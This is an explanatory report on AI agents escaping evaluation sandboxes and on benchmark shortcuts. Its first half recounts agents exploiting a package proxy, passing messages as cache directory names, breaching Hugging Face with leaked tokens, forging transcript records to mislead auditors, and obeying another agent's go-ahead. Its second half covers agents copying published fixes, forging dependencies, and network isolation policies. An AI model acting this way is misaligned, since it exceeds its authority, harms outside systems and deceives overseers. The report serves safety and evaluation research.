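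By 26 May, agents had also exploited a vulnerability in the proxy to reach the internet through its connection, relying partly on information from the message board. An internal team noticed some of the messages and the forbidden internet access around that time. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled an outage in July did not know about the board or understand its significance.

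Also on 26 May, agents in a separate research workload misused the web cache. They found six Hugging Face access tokens that belonged to other people and had become public. With these they created a repository and set up a small relay program on Hugging Face's servers without needing their own account.

OpenAI later found that training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a local social media site, but the site had no way to set one. The agent searched its environment, found that its browser had administrator rights, used them to change the time and received a positive reward.

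Such probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal research model behind most of the July attack. The rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant in that run, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks the communication began because agents generalised from tasks that had trained them to use an approved tool to work together.

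The audit of Avalon-M1 found probing but did not show whether it increased, so OpenAI's finding is stronger evidence that training can reinforce probing. However, OpenAI identified these cases afterwards by reviewing the model's written reasoning, and its chart of probing covers only part of one run. In the social media example, the agent also used the extra access for its assigned task, so the reward for completing that task can explain the behavior without a general tendency to acquire access.

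### The June evaluation and the alert of 27 June

The next events occurred while OpenAI was evaluating models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a known flaw in a program to obtain a flag. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had reduced their refusals of hacking requests and turned off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking in its products. The rate at which agents attacked other systems in this evaluation is therefore a poor guide to the rate in ordinary training or in deployed products.

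On 26 June, agents in this evaluation used a previously unknown vulnerability to become administrators of the proxy. Within three days, they could run their own programs on it.

A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June after detecting a port sweep, a systematic search for reachable services on a network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and recognised that agents were using the proxy as a message board and to reach other systems. On-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue.

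The agents kept using the proxy heavily until it broke down late on 4 July. Responders then found the compromise, took the proxy offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI removed the shared credentials from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the types of request that agents could send. It also moved to a rebuilt proxy, and the move erased the message board. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem.

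### Back on the internet within two days

The rebuilt proxy came online early on 6 July, and OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations the next day. Shortly after midnight on 8 July (UTC), agents used the new proxy to reach a public website. OpenAI had fixed the vulnerability that gave agents administrator rights, but the proxy still had an internet connection and served many sandboxes.

The most detailed account of the following days is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers at METR, which evaluates AI models, and one at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. During six days at OpenAI, they examined about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board. This was too much to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack.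 They found errors in its analysis and expect that others remain. OpenAI set the period they could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, and some of them had tasks that nobody could solve as instructed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a previously solved one.

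One agent with an impossible task noticed that it could see files other agents had fetched through the proxy and could create directories in the proxy's cache. At about 23:00 on 8 July, it created a directory whose name was a request for help. Other agents found the request and replied in the same way, and after three hours 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. They needed only the permissions for installing packages. JFrog's documentation rules out uploads to this kind of cache, but the agents did not need to upload files because they wrote their messages as directory names.

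This was the second board of the July run. The first began about five hours earlier, when agents started requesting discussion pages with made-up names from a code host, and the proxy stored those names in its cache. A read-only rule like the one in Codex would have stopped agents from creating directories, which requires a request method the rule blocks. It probably wouldn't have stopped the first board, which seems to have worked through ordinary page requests. OpenAI doesn't specify which types of request it had restricted on 6 July.

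By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board. Wijk and colleagues identified roughly 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. To send a file, an agent cut it into hundreds or thousands of pieces and encoded each piece as a name. A single request can carry only a little information, but an agent can get around that limit by sending thousands of them.

That part of the package cache eventually held about 20 million entries, 1.2 million of which belonged to the message board. From an initial sample of the rest, Wijk and colleagues estimate that less than 5% came from ordinary use of the proxy. Most seemed to come from agents' attempts to reach websites related to the evaluation or to exchange data with other systems.

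### From the proxy to Hugging Face

On 9 July, two agents independently gained full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes. One then tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt. The agent got out by exploiting the package proxy instead.

The agents soon found a more convenient connection. Agents took control of a sandbox at the cloud company Modal, where a customer was running a related hacking benchmark. From it, they could run programs and send requests that the package proxy couldn't handle. They also found exposed credentials for an account at a storage service that OpenAI doesn't name, and used the account to store data and attack files.

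Next, the agents turned to Hugging Face. On 10 July, one agent found 14 working credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board, where agents in other sandboxes could use them. On 11 July, agents exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities in Hugging Face's systems, first to read internal data and then to run their own commands. In less than 13 hours, they went from one server process to administrator-level access across several clusters, which are groups of connected servers. They ran code on 41 production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

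Roughly 700 agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined. Many agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not determine, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

OpenAI connected the attack to its own evaluation only on 20 July, after another alert. By then, agents had also become administrators of one of OpenAI's research clusters by breaking out of the proxy's container onto its host machine. A package proxy inside a company's network can therefore expose that company's own systems, whereas a sandbox that connects directly to PyPI doesn't need access to them.

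### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

Within hours of the main board's first message, the agents had worked out from public information how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so they spent the following days looking for ways to deceive it.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, and agents did download private files from a related benchmark. In either case, they were pursuing a better score. But they were mistaken about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have submitted the calculated flags for full marks without attacking anyone.

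The message board helped agents do things they probably couldn't have done alone. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts but from which the others could learn something about the scorer. An agent's interest in its own score explains this less well than it explains copying a bug fix. But many of these agents had little budget left or thought they had already spoiled their chances, so they had little to lose.

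Messages sent through the proxy also changed what agents were willing to do. One agent recognised that its instructions did not cover an attack on Hugging Face and paused. It continued after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. It treated the go-ahead as authorisation without checking whether the other agent had the authority to give it. Other agents refused because they considered the attack unethical.

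Agents developed a way to make a transcript record one command while the sandbox ran another, and shared it on the board. At least 96 of the incident's transcripts, about 7%, contain such false records. Wijk and colleagues found only small tests, but more careful deception would have been harder to detect. An auditor who relies on the commands in an agent's log, as in the searches for copied fixes described earlier, therefore needs to know that the agent couldn't alter that log.

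### An allowlist includes the reach of its destinations

In August 2026, GitLab, which makes a software development platform, concluded in *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* that a workload able to take over an allowlisted destination can reach anything that destination can reach. Developers usually judge an allowlist entry by what data could leave through it, but GitLab argues that they also have to consider what the destination itself can connect to.

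OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet directly on 9 July. But they allowed connections to the package proxy, which had internet access, and the agents gained that access by exploiting the proxy. An allowlist with only one entry can therefore open the whole web to agents if that entry is connected to the internet and can be exploited.

The proxy had four properties that the agents used, and only two required a vulnerability.

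| Property of the proxy | What agents used it for | Did they need a vulnerability? |
|---|---|---|
| It stores things at a user's request | Notes, files and programs | No |
| It serves many sandboxes | Exchanging messages and dividing up work | No |
| It runs software of its own | Gaining administrator rights | Yes |
| It has its own network connections | Reaching the internet | Yes |

Patches can remove the vulnerabilities, but a fully patched proxy may still let agents store data and exchange messages. JFrog confirmed that OpenAI's models had found previously unknown vulnerabilities in self-hosted copies of Artifactory, and it released fixes for all customers. By early September, attackers were exploiting another Artifactory vulnerability, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026). The advisory doesn't connect those attacks to AI agents,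 but it shows that fixing the first set of flaws had not made Artifactory safe to treat as a sealed boundary.

GitLab's argument also applies to the public destinations on product allowlists. An agent is unlikely to take over PyPI, but the broadest cloud entries also admit customers' rented servers, which those customers may secure badly. The agents used one such system, the sandbox at Modal, as a general connection to the internet, even though Modal's own platform remained secure. If an allowlist permits every customer's server at a cloud provider, an agent needs to take over only one to use that server's connections.

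An agent can sometimes reach beyond the allowlist without taking over a permitted service. The public Go module proxy fetches code from GitHub for anyone who asks, and the relay that agents set up on Hugging Face in May was a program of the kind the platform normally lets users run. To estimate an agent's reach, a developer has to consider what each permitted service will fetch or run for its users, as well as what an intruder could make it do.

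### Was it a badly built sandbox?

Several security experts blamed OpenAI's design. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Joshua Saxe of Abundant Security says OpenAI should probably have found a way to run the tests with no connection to other systems. Stephen Casper of Harvard's Kennedy School thought the environment was neither well isolated nor well monitored. Saxe acknowledged that he didn't know the details of the setup, and neither expert had OpenAI's technical report yet.

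Jason Keirstead of LangGuard AI argued to The Stack, a technology news site, that agents never needed a live caching proxy to install software. He said they could ask a person or another agent to place packages in a read-only location. That location would have had none of the proxy's four properties, as long as agents could not write to it and it did not rely on an exploitable service.

OpenAI's later report supports much of this criticism. The shared credentials and the proxy's internet connection were design choices, and staff let the evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June. OpenAI also had a monitor for models' written reasoning but did not run it on these evaluations. The company estimates that the monitor's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But Keirstead went too far in suggesting that nothing monitored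 the environment, because OpenAI's security tools raised alerts in June and early July.

The technical report complicates The Stack's conclusion that the design of the sandboxes was not the problem. The Stack based that conclusion on OpenAI's first disclosures, which attributed the escape to a vulnerability in the package proxy. But agents also gained control of the machines around their sandboxes on 9 July, and OpenAI waited until after the incident to require that all workloads on that platform run in microVMs, small virtual machines that isolate programs more strongly than containers do. Network controls still blocked the agents' direct route to the internet, so they needed the proxy to reach it.

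In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (September 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the incident with Wijk and Greenblatt, calls focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle". She argues that developers can strengthen a sandbox, but agents will be much more capable six months later and, if they have the same motivations, will search for whatever weaknesses remain. She wants AI companies and governments to agree on common standards so that developers stop producing models with a motive to cheat.

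In early July, agents were back on the internet less than two days after OpenAI rebuilt the proxy, which appears to support Cotra. But this is weak evidence that isolation cannot work, because OpenAI had replaced one shared, internet-connected proxy with another and had not tried Keirstead's or Saxe's proposal. For a task that can run on packages prepared in advance, either proposal would have removed the route the agents used.

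Cotra's argument is stronger for tasks that need a live service. A developer can't prove that such a service has no unknown vulnerabilities, and agents get better at finding them, so safety depends partly on whether agents look. Judging by the July evidence, the sandbox was badly built for the models inside it, and a better one would probably have prevented this attack. The agents' motivation still matters because it determines how many other weaknesses they will test.

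OpenAI has some evidence that developers can reduce models' tendency to attack. After the incident, it created a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software. These are OpenAI's own early results on one benchmark, and a lower rate still leaves many attempts across millions of rollouts.

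Rewarding an agent for breaking a rule during training can gradually undo the effect of telling it to follow that rule. OpenAI is therefore adding graders that assess how an agent completed a task and reward it for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This would change the incentive in cases like the missing protein file, where the agent had no legitimate way to succeed. OpenAI has not yet reported how well these graders work.

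## How much closing the network changed agents' scores

Copying a published fix raises an agent's score only if the agent would otherwise have failed the task, so many agents can use a route that adds little to their scores. To measure how much a route adds, researchers run the same model on the same tasks with the route open and then closed. The comparisons below all come from evaluations, in which the models were no longer learning.

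### Cursor's audit of Opus 4.8 Max

Cursor, the company behind the Composer models, published a comparison of this kind in June 2026. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an auditor Cursor built for the comparison, an agent that reads other agents' transcripts. Cursor gave it 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort (Opus 4.8 Max) on SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. The auditor judged whether the agent had retrieved the known answer. It saw the problem statement and everything the agent did, but not whether the solution passed, so it couldn't treat a pass as a sign of copying.

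In 57% of the transcripts in Cursor's study, the agent found the merged pull request or the fixed source file on the public web and reproduced the fix almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the repository's later history. Of the successful attempts, 63% had retrieved the answer. The 57% and 9% are shares of all transcripts, though Liu and colleagues later restated them as shares of all reward hacks.

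Agents sometimes worked out that a fix must exist. In a task based on a 2019 bug in jq, a data-processing tool, the agent tried to reproduce the bug with the sandbox's copy of jq. The sandbox's image was made after the bug was fixed, so jq worked correctly. The agent concluded that somebody had already solved the problem and began looking for the solution. Another agent found a web page that mirrored the benchmark, including the hidden tests and the reference patch.

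Cursor then repeated the runs in a strict setting. It replaced each repository's history with a single commit and restored the original only for scoring. It also sent all traffic through a proxy that blocked everything except an allowlist of package indexes, so agents could still install dependencies. The second benchmark in the table, SWE-bench Multilingual, has 300 tasks in nine programming languages.

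| Model | Drop on SWE-bench Pro (points) | Drop on SWE-bench Multilingual (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 Max | 14.1 (from 87.1% to 73.0%) | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 20.7 (from 74.7% to 54.0%) | 7.5 |
| Opus 4.6 | Under 1 | Under 1 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high effort | Not given | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | Not given | 3.4 |

Composer 2.5 lost the most on SWE-bench Pro, and Cursor no longer treats its own model's standard score there as reliable. GPT models generally lost less. Agents also seem to lose more at higher effort settings. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 lost between 3.8 and 5.2 points at its three lower effort settings, and 8.2 and 9.1 points at the two highest. An agent that works longer has more time to search, and Jain reports that agents tried to cheat more often when the prompt told them to keep working without stopping.

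The smaller gaps, such as a drop of 3 or 4 points for a single GPT model, could be chance. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites an experiment in which ten identical runs on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points. But all 18 combinations of model and effort in Cursor's table for SWE-bench Multilingual scored lower in the strict setting, which chance alone would rarely produce.

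### Why the score fell by much less than the copying

Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful attempts. If the audited attempts are the ones behind its published score of 87.1, the attempts that retrieved the fix contributed about 55 of those points. Yet the score fell by only 14 points when Cursor closed the routes.

| Result in the standard setting | Points |
|---|---|
| Solved after retrieving the answer | 54.9 |
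| Solved without retrieving it | 32.2 |
| Failed | 12.9 |

In the strict setting the model scored 73.0. At least 27.9 of those points must have come from tasks on which it had earlier copied the answer, because all the other tasks together are worth only 45.1. That minimum would require the model to have solved every task it had failed before, which is very unlikely. If it failed those tasks again but solved everything it had previously solved without help, 40.8 points came from tasks on which it had copied. The model could therefore solve at least half of the tasks on which it had copied, and probably about three quarters.

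An agent that solved a task in the strict setting may have reasoned its way to a fix, remembered the published one from its training data, or found it through a route that was still open. The package indexes were open, and a later release of the project often contains the fix. Cursor doesn't report how many agents in the strict setting found answers through the indexes, so the 14-point drop may understate how far scores would have fallen under full isolation.

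The drop in score depends on two quantities:

drop in score ≈ share of attempts that succeed by retrieval × share of those that would otherwise fail

For Opus 4.8 Max, that is roughly 55 × 0.26, or 14 points. The first number is how often agents use a route, and the second is how much they need it. A benchmark's users care mainly about the product, because it measures how far the score overstates the model's ability. In training, the first number matters by itself, because copying earns full reward even when the agent could have written the fix. A developer who measured only the 14-point change in score might miss that the model was using the route on more than half of all tasks.

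### Sixty trials with and without isolation

Liu and colleagues ran a smaller comparison with the open model Qwen3.8-27B on 60 SWE-bench Pro trials. The agent solved 39 (65.0%) with the repository's history intact and the network open, and 30 (50.0%) with the history removed and the network closed. The researchers found that 19 of the 39 successes had used a shortcut, and found no shortcuts in the isolated setting.

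The score again fell by less than the number of tasks solved with a shortcut, dropping by 9 successes rather than 19. The model could apparently have solved about half of those 19 tasks without the shortcut, compared with about three quarters for the stronger Opus 4.8 Max. This difference makes sense because a weaker model depends more on having the answer. But weaker models don't necessarily use shortcuts more often. Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller model, exploited the same open setting much less.

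In 17 of the 19 cases the agent extracted the fix from the history, and in 7 it downloaded source code over the network. Those add up to 24, so at least five attempts used both routes. At most two attempts can have depended on the network without the history. Most of the 15-point gap therefore probably comes from the history, which was already on the sandbox's disk, and the experiment says little about the network's own contribution. (In 13 cases the agent also read the hidden tests.)

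If the trials are independent, a 95% interval for the difference runs from slightly below zero to a little over 32 points.

Cursor's agents had the opposite preference, with 57% looking upstream and 9% using the history. Both groups of agents had a complete history available in at least some images, so the difference probably comes from the models and prompts. This also means that the effect of closing the network on one model's scores can't be assumed to hold for another model. Both studies closed the two routes together, so their results don't show how much each route affected the scores.

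### Closing only the network

*Shortcutting the Fix* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) did separate them. The NVIDIA researchers removed later commits from every sandbox and varied only whether the network was fully open or fully closed. They tested three open models on SWE-bench Multilingual, with three attempts at each of its 300 tasks. The same three models each read every transcript, including their own, and decided by majority vote whether the agent had used a shortcut. The researchers defined shortcuts more broadly than Cursor did and included writing code from memory of the published version.

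| Model | Network | Score (%) | Solved with a detected shortcut (%) | Solved without one (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Open | 80.6 | 35.7 | 44.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Closed | 71.2 | 15.2 | 56.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Open | 87.7 | 63.9 | 23.8 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Closed | 75.1 | 18.6 | 56.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Open | 89.6 | 72.1 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Closed | 76.9 | 26.3 | 50.6 |

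The last column is the score minus the previous column. Closing the network lowered the scores by 9 to 13 points, which is direct evidence that network access raises scores even when the history is gone.

The table also helps explain what may have happened to the missing points in Cursor's study. When Ludwig and colleagues closed the network, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's shortcut-aided successes fell by 46 points, but its successes without a detected shortcut rose by 33, so its overall score fell by only 13. On many tasks, the agent had been downloading a fix it could have produced itself.

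Part of the rest came from memory. Agents successfully used remembered code in 23% to 34% of attempts with the network closed, up from 13% to 21% with it open. These rates are rough because recall is hard for a judge to distinguish from reasoning. Two of the researchers checked 100 of Qwen's closed-network attempts by hand and counted 24 successful shortcuts. The judges counted 30, and only 12 were in both counts. With the network open, the researchers and the judges agreed on 93 of 100 attempts.

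Closing the network can also lower an agent's score by blocking legitimate resources it needs, such as documentation or a missing dependency. Two further results suggest that this accounts for little of the drop.

Ludwig and colleagues told agents to write an original solution and not to consult the upstream project, later commits or their memory of the published code. With this instruction and an open network, the three models scored 73.4%, 75.3% and 76.9%, close to their scores with the network closed and no such instruction. If the network had provided much legitimate help, the instructed agents should have scored higher than they did with it closed. However, the instruction also told agents not to seek hints or information from outside, so some may have avoided harmless lookups.

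The other result comes from DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 tasks that its makers describe as original. Agents looked for outside answers about as often as before, but with an open network they used a shortcut to solve only 3% to 8% of attempts. Closing the network lowered scores by 1.5 to 4.4 points. Drops of that size could be due to chance. They also put a rough upper limit on how much ordinary help the network gave on tasks of this kind.

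*OpenProblemBench* (2026) uses 82 problems from the theoretical sciences that had no published answer. Qwen3.8-Max solved 5 with web access and 5 without it. Its substantial partial results rose from 59 without access to 68 with it. But switching the software around the agent, with the network closed both times, changed that count by the same amount, so the benefit of web access is uncertain.

### Scores fall while attempts continue

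Closing the network hardly changed how often agents tried to find an answer. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Ludwig and colleagues detected attempts in 90.1% of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's transcripts with an open network and 91.0% with a closed one. The rates for the other two models changed by at most 2 percentage points. A drop in score therefore shows that the restriction blocked answers, not that the agent stopped looking.

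*Coding or Cheating?* found the same persistence on 20 private tasks from three large projects, including the Linux kernel. The sandboxes had no network and no later repository history, and agents could only read files. Nearly every model still tried to recover the fix, most often on the harder tasks. One agent recognised that it was probably in a benchmark, examined the repository's internal storage, tried to contact the kernel's website and searched the disk for another copy of the source. It then gave up and planned its own fix.

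The baseline model, Opus 4.8, was the exception. Its only flagged action was a query about installed packages on a build problem, where such a query is ordinary work. Cursor had found the same model looking up fixes in 57% of its transcripts, but with public tasks, an open network and the highest effort setting. The difference shows how strongly the rate depends on the setup.

More recent Claude models retrieved fixes less often even with an open network. In early runs on SWE-bench Verified, Liu and Han found that DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the upstream fix in 312 of 439 trials (71%), while Claude models from the Opus 5 family did so in 4 of 445. Jain's conclusion from the earlier Opus 4.6 and 4.8, that newer models hack far more, evidently didn't hold for later Claude models.

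DeepSeek and Qwen agents passed 96% of the trials in which they fetched the fix and 71% of those in which they never used the network. This 25-point gap is larger than the drops Ludwig and colleagues measured, but it compares different attempts, and agents may have chosen to search on particular kinds of task. Liu and Han discarded all the scores from these runs and repeated the work offline.

### Blocking selected hosts

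Some researchers closed only the destinations most likely to hold the answer. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that a frontier model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved 237 of them, or about two thirds. That share is somewhat below the estimate for Opus 4.8 Max. The 114 tasks it no longer solved make up nearly 16% of the original 731. The net drop in its score may be smaller, because the researchers don't report how many previously failed tasks the model solved in the second run.

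Another revision of the same benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, appeared in September 2026. According to Dan and colleagues, its makers blocked code hosts, hid files that revealed the tests and repaired 102 faulty tasks. With the leaks blocked, one model failed 186 tasks it had previously passed and passed 15 it had previously failed. That is a net loss of 171 tasks, or about 23 percentage points if the comparison covered all 731 tasks.

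That is the largest drop among these comparisons, but it includes the effects of both hiding the test files and restricting the network. The network rule was a blocklist, which refuses named destinations and permits all others, so the result doesn't show how agents score under an allowlist that permits only package indexes.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, also uses a blocklist. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes sandboxes that hide the repository's history and block five GitHub domains. In these sandboxes, GPT-5.4 scored 54.7%, compared with the 57.7% OpenAI had reported, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%, compared with Anthropic's 53.4%. These small differences fit Cursor's finding that Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing from the open routes. However, the organisations used different agent software, which can change a score by several points.

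When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, agents' scores fell by 15% on the few questions whose answers they had found there. That comes to about half a point across all of Humanity's Last Exam. CAISI describes the 15% as a fall in the models' performance, which sounds like a loss across a whole benchmark.

### When the score has no room to fall

As models improve, closing the network can stop affecting scores even if the route stays just as useful for copying. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks, leaving 642. They then ran agents with an allowlist containing only the model's address, so the agents could not reach code hosts or package indexes. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks.

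An open network could add at most 0.6 points to that score. When the researchers left the network open, Opus 5 still contacted code hosts in 32 of 642 attempts (5%) and downloaded the task's own repository in 25. Comparing scores on this benchmark would therefore show almost no effect of network access, even though the transcripts show agents using it. The score with the network closed may still include fixes the model remembered, since all of the fixes were public before its release.

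Isolation can also push agents towards shortcuts that need no network, such as faking a dependency they can't download. Gemini 3.8 Flash edited the sandbox's stored Go modules or invented their records in three tasks, and Opus 5 and Inkling forged a module version. All these solutions passed the tests in the agent's own sandbox but failed in a clean copy, because the forged files weren't part of the submitted patch. Scores from a closed sandbox can therefore also be inflated unless the patch is graded in a clean copy.

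### The missing comparison with an allowlist

None of these experiments compares a closed network with a typical allowlist while holding everything else fixed. Ludwig and colleagues tested only fully open and fully closed networks. Cursor allowed package indexes in every setting it tested. The two studies had no models in common, so subtracting one set of results from the other would mostly measure differences between models.

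Islo Labs' *reward-hack-bench* comes closest in its aim. Each of its eight tasks has a prompt that includes a way to fetch the published solution. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in every trial with an open network and in none under what the company calls the right network policy. The summary doesn't list the destinations that policy permits. Because the prompt supplies the shortcut, the test shows whether a policy can block a known route but doesn't show what agents would find for themselves.

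A direct test would remove the later history and run one model under three network settings: fully open, package indexes only, and closed. The difference in scores between the last two would measure what the package indexes add. Researchers would then have to read the transcripts to see how much of that difference came from fixes taken from later releases and how much from dependencies that the tests needed.

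The test would also have to be large. Liu and Han calculate that a single pair of runs on about 450 coding tasks has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points. If package indexes add only 2 or 3 points to the score, researchers would need more tasks or several runs in each setting to detect the effect, even if agents took fixes from the indexes on far more than 2 or 3% of tasks.

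## Narrower network rules and what they cost

Developers can choose from several settings between an open package index and a closed network. Each one blocks some ways to obtain an answer, along with some ordinary work.

An invented Go library called calfeed can show both effects. It reads calendar files, but a bug shifts repeating events by an hour when the clocks change. A contributor published a fix in a pull request on 6 May 2025, a maintainer merged it on 12 May, and version 1.8.1 included it on 3 June. A year later, a developer turns the bug into a training task. The sandbox contains the repository as it stood just before the merge, without any later history. Some packages that calfeed needs are missing from the sandbox image.

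### Blocking the code host but not the index

If the first allowlist permits GitHub and the public Go module proxy, the agent can open the pull request and copy both the fix and its tests. It can also download any other program or dataset published on GitHub. This allowlist blocks almost no honest work, though the agent can't read manuals or forums on other sites.

The developer then removes GitHub from the allowlist. The agent loses the pull request's discussion but can still get the fix, because the Go module proxy serves the project's later commits. The agent also loses things an engineer would normally use, such as bug reports about calfeed's dependencies and tools distributed only through GitHub.

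*VulnBump* (Pasiunaite, McMorrow and colleagues, 2026) evaluated agents under a rule of this kind. Each of its 307 tasks asks an agent to replace a vulnerable dependency with a safe version without breaking the project. The agents needed live package indexes for this, but the researchers blocked GitHub and three services that mirror its files.

Blocking GitHub also kept agents from reading release notes there, which can explain how to adapt a project to a new version. The researchers had to put copies of the build tool Gradle in the sandbox, because projects that use it would otherwise have downloaded it from GitHub. They exempted two of the 43 repositories because those two fetch files from GitHub during setup. For these, the agent's web-fetching tool still blocked GitHub, but a shell command could reach it.

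### Denials written for one task

The next policy permits Go modules in general but denies calfeed's own. In the ordered rule lists that Zarov and colleagues use for Avalon-M1, the denial has to come first, because a request for calfeed would otherwise match the general permission. A policy in this format could look as follows:

| Order | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allow versions 1.7.0 and 1.8.0 of calfeed | The agent may want to compare older releases |
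| 2 | Deny all other requests for modules in calfeed's repository | Later releases and commits contain the fix |
| 3 | Deny the same modules under the names of known forks | Forks carry the same versions |
| 4 | Allow Go modules | The project and its tests need other packages |
| 5 | Refuse everything else | Nothing else is necessary |

The first rule adds to the approach of Zarov and colleagues, who deny every module path in the task's repository. Without the first rule, the agent couldn't download version 1.7.0 to check whether the bug is new, which is ordinary debugging. The denials can also break an installation if one of the test packages requires calfeed.

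This policy would be too strict for setup, which has to clone calfeed from GitHub. The environment therefore uses a looser policy while it clones the repository and deletes the later history, then switches to this one before the agent starts. The switch closes existing connections, so a download from GitHub that began during setup can't finish in the agent phase. If the tests need the network, the environment can apply another policy for grading. Du and colleagues also use separate rules for each phase. Their firewall runs in a privileged companion container that the agent can't modify.

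The Avalon-M1 proxy also has an audit mode, which logs the requests a policy would refuse but lets them through. A developer can use it to find out which legitimate requests a new rule would block before the rule affects any rewards.

The agent can still download every Go module that isn't on the deny list, including other calendar libraries that handle clock changes correctly, programs that include a copy of calfeed in their source, and any fork that the developer missed. The same module may also be available from another server. *Permission Denied* (2026), a paper on testing coding agents in restricted environments, includes both the main Go proxy and goproxy.io, a second service of the same kind, in a domain list. A denial that names only one of these hosts doesn't apply to the other.

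Keeping such lists complete takes continuous work. Avalon-M1's software environments contain more than 91,000 tasks. Not all of them come from public repositories, but there are still far too many for handwritten lists. A program can collect the forks that a code host records, but it has to run again as people create new ones, and it won't find renamed copies. Zarov and colleagues audited between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions every one to three days to look for leaks and other faults. During the run they merged 305 fixes for environment problems of all kinds.

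### Snapshots and internal mirrors

A developer who uses a dated copy of the index no longer has to list forks. If the sandbox can install packages only from a snapshot of 5 May 2025, no release, fork or copied file in that snapshot can contain calfeed's fix, unless the contributor published the code before opening the pull request.

The snapshot has to predate the pull request, because the Go proxy may have stored the contributor's commit before the merge. The snapshot also has to refuse requests for anything it doesn't hold, because a mirror that fetches missing packages from the live proxy would fetch the fix too.

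The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a network that can serve packages this way. The company Reflection trained its open-weight model Beam on more than 100 million rollouts in four weeks. Each sandbox's traffic goes through its own component, which passes on only what the policy allows. Permitted requests go to a shared egress service, together with the sandbox's identity and policy. The service caches responses and keeps a log for each sandbox. The policy can direct package requests to an internal mirror or a selected snapshot, though some traffic still reaches outside services. The agent uses its normal package installer whichever copy of the index supplies the files.

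To decrypt traffic, Reflection had to install its own certificate in several places in each sandbox and configure common package managers to trust it. Programs that keep their own list of trusted certificates need extra setup, and programs that accept only one particular certificate don't work with decryption. An agent may then spend part of a rollout on a connection error unrelated to its task.

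Each task also needs its own snapshot date, because a single early snapshot would lack packages that the more recent projects require, and a single late one would contain many of the fixes. Zarov and colleagues apply the same principle to forecasting and trading tasks, where they count any data from after the agent's first decision as a leak.

Snapshots don't suit every kind of task. When a developer makes a task by inserting a bug into working code, an older release contains the answer, so the developer still has to block the project by name. For dependency upgrades, a snapshot can block the assigned work. Pasiunaite and colleagues pinned many of their repositories to old commits so that they would contain known vulnerabilities. The safe version often came out later, so a snapshot from the date of the commit wouldn't include it.

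A snapshot can also keep tasks working. In the same benchmark, at least one upgrade failed because a package was no longer on PyPI, and a stored copy would have prevented that. But a snapshot hardly restricts access to general-purpose resources. Calfeed's agent could still install any compiler, dataset or small model published as a Go module before 5 May 2025.

### Working with no network

Without a network, the agent has only the files in the image and what the model learned in earlier training. The image can still contain the answer, for instance if calfeed 1.8.1 is among the installed packages. An agent that works honestly depends on the developer having predicted what it would need. It can't add a package, and a test that needs a missing one fails no matter how good the patch is.

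Du and colleagues avoid the problem with tests by packaging the tests' dependencies in the task image. In their comparison, this raised the median grading time from 2.7 to 3.8 seconds, but they kept the change because rewards no longer depended on an outside service. Preparing the whole environment in advance saves time overall, since a prebuilt image was ready in about 1 second and building it for each rollout took 36 seconds.

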